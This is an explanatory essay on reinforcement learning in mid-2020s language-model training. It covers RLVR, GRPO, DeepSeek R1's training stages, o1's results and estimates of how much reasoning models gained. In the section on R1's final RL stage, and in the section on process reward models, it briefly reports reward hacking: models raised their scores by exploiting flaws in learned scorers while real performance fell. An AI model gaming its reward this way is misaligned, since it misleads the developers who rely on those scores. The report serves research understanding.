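# Reinforcement learning as the driver of AI progress in the mid-2020s, and whether the next advance will come from a different technique

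## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. From late 2024, AI developers used RL on a large scale to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training them to reason in writing before they answer. Many researchers now describe recent AI history as a series of techniques, in which developers first trained ever larger models on ever more text, then turned to RL, and will need a third technique once RL yields smaller improvements. Whether this description is right depends on how the stages of training work and on what counts as a new technique.

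### The stages of training

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, given "The capital of France is", the model learns to put a high probability on "Paris". Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue the text when a user wants an answer. All later training is called post-training.

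The simplest kind of post-training is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages.

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and RL trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. That request has no answer key, so the score has to reflect clarity, accuracy and completeness.

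In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program or an answer key. In Lambert's contrasting example, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, regardless of how the model got there. For a programming task, the script runs the model's code against tests, such as checking that a function that computes Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth.

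A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer, such as the running total 2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10 and so on in the primes example. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by RL, to write a chain of thought before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation used while the model answers. Writing a longer chain of thought increases it, as does asking the model the same question 64 times and keeping the most common answer.

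Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per token of text for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). A model with a billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to pretrain.

### From larger models to reasoning models

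Until 2023, AI progress came mainly from growth in pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord dates this era to 2018–2023 and credits much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. GPT-4.5 increased pretraining another tenfold, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. Models were also post-trained in the later part of this era. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes a stable recipe of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with the last two dating from about 2022.

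OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and reported that its performance rose both with more RL and with more time spent thinking. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed on 20 January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone could download, and described the training method in detail in an accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Simon Willison found in *2025*, his annual review of language models, that every notable laboratory released at least one reasoning model that year, and Sebastian Raschka reached much the same conclusion in *The State Of LLMs 2025*. Lambert's table of notable reasoning-model reports for 2025 has 26 entries.

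The underlying idea was older. Lambert points to methods from 2022 and 2023 that already rewarded chains of thought for reaching the right answer, though they either did not scale as far or reduced the model's general ability. He also notes that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that pretraining had to reach a certain level first.

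### Three claims that often run together

The narrowest claim is that RL was the main source of gains in 2024 and 2025. Karpathy holds a version of it. In the passage Willison quotes, he argues that RLVR delivered so much capability per dollar that laboratories used compute for it that they had originally meant for pretraining. The resulting models were similar in size but had much longer RL runs, and he attributes most of the year's progress to that. This is a well-placed observer's judgement about what companies did, but he doesn't measure how much each stage contributed.

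RL's contribution is hard to separate from pretraining's, because RL starts from a pretrained model. Shortly after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the real innovation was V3, DeepSeek's earlier pretrained model, and that producing R1 from it had probably been very cheap. If the same RL run would have achieved little on a weaker base model, part of the improvement seen during RL is due to pretraining.

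A broader claim is that progress comes in steps, each from a new technique whose returns then shrink. Amodei uses round numbers to illustrate a scaling law, the regular relation between training effort and performance. A $1 million model might solve 20% of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 million, and going from 40% to 60% costs an extra $90 million. Returns per dollar fall from the start even though the method is working exactly as expected, so falling returns don't show that a technique is exhausted. For progress to come in steps, either the gain from each tenfold increase in spending must itself get smaller, or nobody can afford the next tenfold increase.

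Amodei also separates two kinds of innovation. Most improve efficiency and shift the curve, so that a twofold "compute multiplier" cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Occasionally, developers change what they scale up or add a new kind of scaling, and he includes the use of RL to train chains of thought in this second group. Scaling up a new technique is inexpensive at first. Amodei wrote that, in January 2025, raising a company's spending on the RL stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. That would produce a visible jump in ability even if the new curve later proved no steeper than the old one.

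Accounts differ on how many steps there have been. Jack Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, lists four breakthroughs, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet and ending with reasoning models. Amodei's account of 2020 to 2024 has two steps. The blogger jbetker (2025), in *The Paradigm*, describes systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and ChatGPT as products of one recipe, broad learning from data followed by RL towards a specific goal. On his reading, the reasoning models of 2024 applied that recipe to a new goal. An essay from the research institute Epoch AI also treats reasoning models as part of a longer trend, in which algorithmic innovations steadily widened the range of tasks AI systems can do.

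The last claim is a forecast that the next step will be a technique other than RL. Jerry Tworek, once among the firmest believers in RL at OpenAI, has moved towards this position. He had regarded large-scale RL as the last missing piece after GPT-4, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese technology press article about two senior researchers who left OpenAI and Google to work on new architectures. He now thinks it did not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

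Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), argued at a Chinese AI conference in July 2026 that training on static human data has reached its ceiling and that agents must learn from experience (金叶子, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). But the experience he describes consists of observations, actions and rewards, the standard ingredients of RL. His forecast supports the idea of a successor to RL only if "RL" means the particular form that laboratories adopted in 2024.

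The forecast also doesn't follow from the other two claims. Even if RL drove the gains of 2024–2025 and progress comes in steps, the next step could be RL on tasks that nobody could score before. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, names evaluation and RL beyond easily checked domains as the next frontier.

### What would make a technique different

Much of this disagreement is about where one technique ends and another begins. At least four features could mark the boundary.

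The first is the source of the training signal, the criterion behind Morris's list. In his account, each breakthrough let models learn from a new kind of data: labelled images, then internet text, then human judgements of good writing, then "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers. RLVR differs from RLHF in using verifiers instead of human judgements.

Techniques can also be divided differently, by their objective, the quantity that training tries to increase. Pretraining and imitation raise log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to an existing text x. RL raises E[r(y)], the average score r of answers y that the model itself produces. RLHF and RLVR share this objective, apart from the penalties that developers add to keep training stable, so this division would date the last change to RLHF in about 2022.

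Techniques can also differ in when learning happens. Usually, a developer trains a model and releases it, and its parameters then stay fixed. Test-time compute does not change this, since a reasoning model that thinks about one problem for an hour keeps nothing from it for the next user. With continual learning, a model would keep learning after release. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode with Sutton and Khurram Javed, describes their company's aim as building agents that keep learning from their own experience.

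The strictest test of a new technique is whether it changes the architecture, the design of the network itself. The newsletter TheSequence observes that almost every leading model of 2026 still contains a transformer, the architecture language models have used since the late 2010s, and that the main improvements come from data, stronger RL, tool use, memory and similar additions. By this standard, the reasoning models of 2024 did not use a new technique.

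RLVR thus counts as a step almost only because of where its training signal comes from. Anyone who accepts it as a step is using a fairly low standard, and should judge the next technique by the same standard.

### A hard case: reinforcement learning on day-long tasks

Suppose a developer builds an environment, which consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the rule that scores the attempt. The task is to repair a faulty billing system, which would take an engineer a full day. In each rollout, or complete attempt, the model reads files, edits code and runs programs, then a set of tests returns pass or fail. The signal comes from a program, the objective is the average score, learning stops before release, and the network is the same transformer. This is RLVR by all four criteria, as was the example of the sum of the primes.

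Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the best reason to hesitate. Ord compares how much information each method can supply. In pretraining, each token carries at most about 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit for the entire attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. A success rate of p yields −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which is 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%.

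With 10,000 tokens per attempt, the ceiling is 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half require a million tokens of output, which lowers the ceiling to a millionth of a bit per token. If output grew in proportion to the length of the task, an eight-hour job would need more than five million tokens and still yield at most one bit.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a repair worked is more useful to a model learning to repair software than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Partial credit would also increase the information RL yields. The gap is still wide enough to affect costs and could make RL on very long tasks uneconomic, but that would not make RL a different technique.

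How developers deal with the shortage of feedback could affect whether the next advance counts as a different technique. The newsletter TechTalks describes a return of process reward models, which score the steps of an attempt as well as its outcome. When a learned model judges those steps, part of the signal no longer comes from a program or an answer key, and the method moves some way back towards RLHF. The same happens with tasks that have no decisive test at the end, such as the research planning and strategic decisions that Scale AI cites as areas of slow progress. If a model kept what it learned from one job to the next after its release, that would be a bigger departure than a new scorer, because it would change when learning happens. Longer tasks don't by themselves make the technique different, since a day-long task with a reliable check at the end uses the same method at a higher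 cost.

Evidence for one of the three claims often has little bearing on the others. Benchmark comparisons can help show whether RL was the main source of gains in 2024–2025, but controlled tests, in which researchers apply RL to a model and hold everything else fixed, are better. Developers' reports and published training recipes help less, because they describe what a company did without isolating what each part contributed. Testing whether progress comes in steps requires a record of gains over many years, along with scaling experiments that measure whether each tenfold increase in compute yields a smaller gain than the last. Evidence of RL's limits can suggest that there is room for a different technique to drive the next advance, but it cannot show which one. That requires results from the proposed successors themselves, compared directly with RL using similar resources.

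## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

To train a reasoning model with RL, developers have the model attempt problems, score its attempts and update its parameters, repeating this cycle thousands of times. OpenAI showed with o1 in 2024 that this could produce large gains, and DeepSeek showed with R1 a few months later how simple the procedure could be.

### One training step

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL alone to its base model, V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, in each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. A program then gave points for a correct answer and for following this format, weighting the two equally.

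The software next calculates each rollout's advantage by comparing its score with the average for all the answers to the same question. The advantage is positive if the score is above average and negative if it is below. The software then makes every token in the rollout a little more likely in its context if the advantage is positive, and a little less likely if it is negative.

This is a crude way to assign credit. When a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, training reinforces that step as much as the rest, and it makes a good idea in a failed attempt less likely. The method works because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so the errors tend to average out over many rollouts. R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

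### The policy gradient and GRPO

In RL terminology the model is a policy, written π, and π(o|q) is the probability that it produces output o in response to question q. Training tries to increase the average score E[r(o)]. Ordinary neural-network training would ask how the score changes when each parameter changes slightly, but an answer key gives no such information. The policy gradient avoids the problem with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the gradient of the average score into

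∇E[r(o)] = E[r(o) ∇log π(o|q)].

The gradient ∇log π(o|q), which the software can calculate for any output, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that output more likely. The score r(o) only sets how far to move. Subtracting a fixed baseline b from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one. A well-chosen baseline also makes the estimate much less noisy. The difference r(o) − b is the basic form of the advantage.

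Methods differ in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final score from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the language model. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the language model may later retract what it wrote at the start.

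*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and takes the group's average score as the baseline. For G outputs o₁ to o_G with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training then maximises

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ) ],

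with ρᵢ = π(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q).

The formula includes the ratio ρ because the model changes while it learns from a batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had generated them (π_old). ρ measures how much more or less likely an output has become since it was generated. DeepSeek's formula calculates the ratio for a whole output, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives a version that calculates it for each token and averages over the output's length.

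Clipping limits how much the model can change from one batch. With ε = 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% doesn't improve the training objective any further. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set a much looser limit of ε = 10. An output could then become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect, and the lower limit of −9 had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek found that a low ε removed the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high ε could make training unstable.

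The last term penalises drift from a reference model, π_ref. With x = π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π(oᵢ|q), the penalty is Dᵢ = x − log x − 1, which is zero when the two models give oᵢ the same probability and positive otherwise. The reference is typically the model RL started from, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. But for R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps and set β to only 0.001, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to its starting point.

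GRPO reduced the computing power this kind of training needs, but it doesn't explain the jump in ability. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, a far smaller gain than R1-Zero's on competition maths a year later. When DeepSeek compared the algorithms on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

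### A worked example

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The total upward push on the two correct attempts equals the total downward push on the six wrong ones.

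If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38. If seven had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to the unusual result in a group, whether a success on a hard problem or a failure on an easy one.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but a small constant, like the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), prevents division by zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, however close some attempts came. The same is true if all eight attempts are correct. R1-Zero's format points are a partial exception, since wrong answers could still differ in format, but the model learns nothing about maths from those differences.

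### Why RL needs a capable base model

RL of this kind can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. At p = 1% that is about 15% of groups. At p = 0.01% it is about one group in 625, and training would use nearly all its computation on attempts from which the model learns nothing. Developers can choose easier problems or sample more answers, but neither helps if the model never succeeds.

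DeepSeek ran into this problem in early experiments. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the performance of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

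Prior training in the subject seems to matter as well as size. DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version post-trained by its own developer. Its grounding in maths apparently made up for some of the disadvantage of its small size. DeepSeek credits V3-Base's exposure to large amounts of maths and code for its ability to produce plausible solutions that RL could then select. Researchers still dispute whether RL adds to what the base model can do or only makes it more reliable.

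### OpenAI's two curves

OpenAI launched o1 with two plots of its accuracy on AIME 2024. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for RL, and the other with the compute used to answer. Both plots had a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. A steady rise on such a plot means that each further gain takes more compute than the last, as in Amodei's scaling-law example.

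OpenAI did not publish the amounts of compute with the plots. A reader commenting on *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that the two axes may cover very different ranges. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but would not spend that much on answering an exam question.

With one attempt per question, o1 solved 74.4% of AIME 2024, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 9.3% according to the appendix of the announcement (the main text has 12%). Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83.3%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. More attempts also raised scores in programming. A version of o1 with extra training for coding scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000.

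The gains were uneven. OpenAI's raters strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which later reasoning models did far better. The comparison with GPT-4o also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI didn't say whether the two models shared a base model.

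### R1-Zero and the growth of response length

DeepSeek's results come closer to isolating the effect of RL, since R1-Zero had no other post-training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the preprint. In the journal version, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% before RL to 77.9% after it. The preprint reported a final score of 71.0%. The difference is about one question on a 15-question paper, but it moves R1-Zero from just below o1's launch score to just above it. Both versions give the same starting score and the same majority-vote score of 86.7%.

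Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length. This is probably because the model more often reaches a correct answer when it checks a result or abandons an approach that isn't working. RL then makes the tokens that begin such checks more likely. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

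DeepSeek attributes this growth entirely to the model's own adaptation, and the steady growth before step 8,200 supports that explanation. But DeepSeek also reports that the developers doubled the maximum answer length at that step, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and that accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. The jump was at least partly due to the developers' change.

Generating more tokens isn't enough without the training. On 366 problems from 2024 maths competitions, the finished R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. DeepSeek then took a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem, which used more tokens than R1, but GPT-4o's score barely improved. Within one long chain of thought, a model can build on earlier steps and correct its mistakes, which it can't do across independent attempts.

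AIME 2024 is a small test, and its questions were public before DeepSeek trained R1. The developers removed training texts that shared a ten-word sequence with test questions but acknowledge that this wouldn't catch paraphrases, so they also tested R1 on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 exam and 79.8% of the 2024 exam, so leaked questions can explain little of the 2024 score.

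### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, and the model was weak at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from V3-Base. The table shows each intermediate version's scores on AIME 2024, Codeforces programming contests (as a rating, like a chess player's) and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges answers to general requests.

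| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 selected samples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

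The first stage made the model's output more readable and improved its handling of general requests, but the model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero. RL recovered most of those points, this time with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek then sampled many answers from this model, kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones, added about 200,000 samples on other subjects such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base to imitate the whole set.

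The final RL stage combined answer checking with reward models trained to score helpfulness and safety. When DeepSeek trained for longer against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. This was a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek therefore used the reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that using such models was feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust.

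R1's extra training stages left it just two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese maths olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The largest gains from these stages were in general usefulness and programming. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence of what RL alone can do for mathematical reasoning, while R1 is closer to what companies release. Later training recipes added still more stages.

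### Why process reward models and tree search fell away

Before R1, many researchers expected that training a model to reason would need more feedback than a score for the final answer. One candidate was the process reward model, which scores individual steps. In principle, this solves the credit problem, because a correct step in a failed attempt can still earn a reward. DeepSeek tried it and found that general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Judging whether a step was right was also difficult, since models did it unreliably and people couldn't check enough steps. And because the scorer was itself a neural network, long training against it led to reward hacking.

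The other candidate was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. It explores a tree of possible continuations, using a value model to choose which branches to explore further. DeepSeek split answers into parts, searched for solutions, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, compared with at most 361 moves in Go. DeepSeek capped the number of branches, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, for the same reason as in PPO, and a poor one steers the search toward the wrong branches.

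Scoring only the final answer avoids most of these difficulties, since there are no steps to define and the answer key is much harder to exploit. The long chain of thought also partly replaces a search, because the model can try one approach, reject it and try another in the same text. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers, and tree search helpful while a model is answering. It also cautions that its failures don't prove either method incapable of producing good reasoning models.

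### A new direction for scaling

To developers, the o1 and R1 results suggested new ways to use computation to make models more capable. Pretraining needs ever more text, and the supply of human writing is limited. DeepSeek names hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute as the keys to RL, in place of large-scale human annotation. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling o1's training "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". R1 then showed that a second company could get similar results with a published algorithm and simple rewards.

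The training cost was low enough that developers could spend much more on it. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours to train (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The total, including R1 and its training data, was $294,000.

Lambert is more measured. He notes that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is almost the textbook definition of RL, and he thinks the main change is in how much training developers devote to each stage. R1 fits that view, since it used a year-old algorithm and a reward about as simple as possible. The differences were a stronger base model and a longer training run.

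### What the developers' reports leave out

OpenAI's announcement doesn't disclose o1's training data, size, algorithm or compute. The company also hid the model's raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders could confirm that o1 scored well but couldn't check how OpenAI had achieved those scores.

DeepSeek published far more, though not enough for anyone to repeat the work exactly. Lambert's table of reasoning-model reports lists R1's data as closed, as it does for 16 of the 26 entries. The revised paper gives the subjects and numbers of the training questions, but some of the figures are hard to reconcile. According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. The paper's data table lists about 80,000 reasoning questions, though it may describe the set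 used for R1.

The cost figures are also incomplete, since the $294,000 excludes the pretraining of V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek describes its failures with small models, process rewards and tree search but gives no scores or costs for them, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no failed runs. Readers can't tell how many attempts preceded each success, or how sensitive the result was to choices such as the clipping limit.

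These gaps matter most for predicting the results of larger runs. OpenAI published its curves without stating the amounts of compute. DeepSeek's curve plots accuracy against training steps in a single run, and the length limit changed partway through, so the curve can't show what ten times as much RL would achieve.

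## How large the gain from reasoning models was

OpenAI's o1 solved eight times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but a gain on one maths exam is hard to compare with gains from earlier advances. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how much extra pretraining would produce the same gain. They have also checked whether overall AI progress sped up when reasoning models appeared.

### The compute-equivalent gain

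In an essay published almost a year after o1's launch, Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The compute-equivalent gain is that amount divided by GPT-4o's actual compute.

The calculation starts with the training compute and benchmark scores of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Epoch AI fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that predicts a model's score from its compute. It then finds the point on the curve where the predicted score equals the reasoning model's score, reads off the compute at that point, C*, and divides by the non-reasoning model's compute, C₀:

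compute-equivalent gain = C* / C₀

Suppose the older model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute would raise the score to 75%, so a reasoning model that scores 75% has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. A score of 90% would need another tenfold increase, for a gain of 100. Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score therefore correspond to large differences in estimated compute.

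On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI estimates a gain of about 9x for o1 over GPT-4o. It thinks o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so the extra compute can't explain much of the gain.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation with two sets of maths problems, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other versions of o1 and its successor o3. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates run from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Epoch AI thinks the gain on these benchmarks is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer architecture.

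The range is wide because of several weaknesses that Epoch AI acknowledges. It had few models to fit each curve, and some test questions may have been in the training data. It also had to guess which earlier model to compare with each reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than reasoning training, and o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If a reasoning model started from a better model than the comparison assumes, the estimate is too high.

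Improvements in pretraining methods push the estimate the other way. Newer models in a family benefit from these improvements as well as from more compute, but the curve attributes the whole gain to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so it converts a given gain in score into too little compute. The largest estimates are also more hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

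OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute either. Epoch AI estimates it at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make o1's score on GPQA Diamond equivalent to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining. But Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores, so the method is partly circular if the essay used the same estimate.

The gain also varied by task. Epoch AI compared matching reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI warns that most benchmarks use closed questions with easily checked answers, the kind of task that suits reasoning models best. The 10% figure therefore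 probably understates the share of real-world tasks that saw no benefit.

### Training or longer thinking

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which helps to separate the effect of the extra training from that of longer thinking. Epoch AI credits training with the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and longer thinking with the further gain when it is on. The two gains were roughly equal. If the total gain were 10x, an even split would mean about 3.2x from each, since the two gains multiply.

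Toby Ord reached a different conclusion from the same data in October 2025. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so Epoch AI's "training" half includes some benefit from writing more. Ord instead compared the models at equal length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and he measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line. This gap is the gain from training when answer length is held fixed, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

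| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Most of the disagreement comes from how each method counts the longer answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with thinking off. On MATH Level 5, answers up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 5.7 points per doubling, so answers two to three times as long would add about 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as a benefit of training, as Epoch AI's method does, raises training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%. One method also measures gains in factors of compute and the other in percentage points, so their results would not match exactly even if both counted the longer answers the same way.

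Ord's straight line can't continue to 100%, and he concedes that this exaggerates the result on Mock AIME. He finds that with an S-shaped curve, training still accounts for the smaller share of the gain.

His figures are better for estimating cost, because answers 30 times as long cost roughly 30 times as much every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for training once. But they are poor evidence of how much RL mattered, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't trained to use such long chains of thought. Nobody knows what it would have scored with 30 times as many tokens. The nearest evidence is DeepSeek's test with GPT-4o, in which a majority vote over 16 answers barely helped. If that is typical, most of the gain requires both the training and the longer thinking, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

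### A faster trend from 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the pace rises on 8 April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, or roughly 1.9x. The size of this increase is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x.

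OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated start of the acceleration. The 90% interval for that start runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, entirely before the release. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that RL caused the acceleration.

This doesn't rule out RL as the driver of progress either, because the result depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models. Across the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a maths index and a measure of the length of tasks models can complete, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating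 curves also predicted well, and a fourth measure, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

An Epoch AI update, with data to 1 September 2026, estimates that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The lines meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that requires them to join without a gap would therefore date the change in pace months too early if progress jumped in September 2024.

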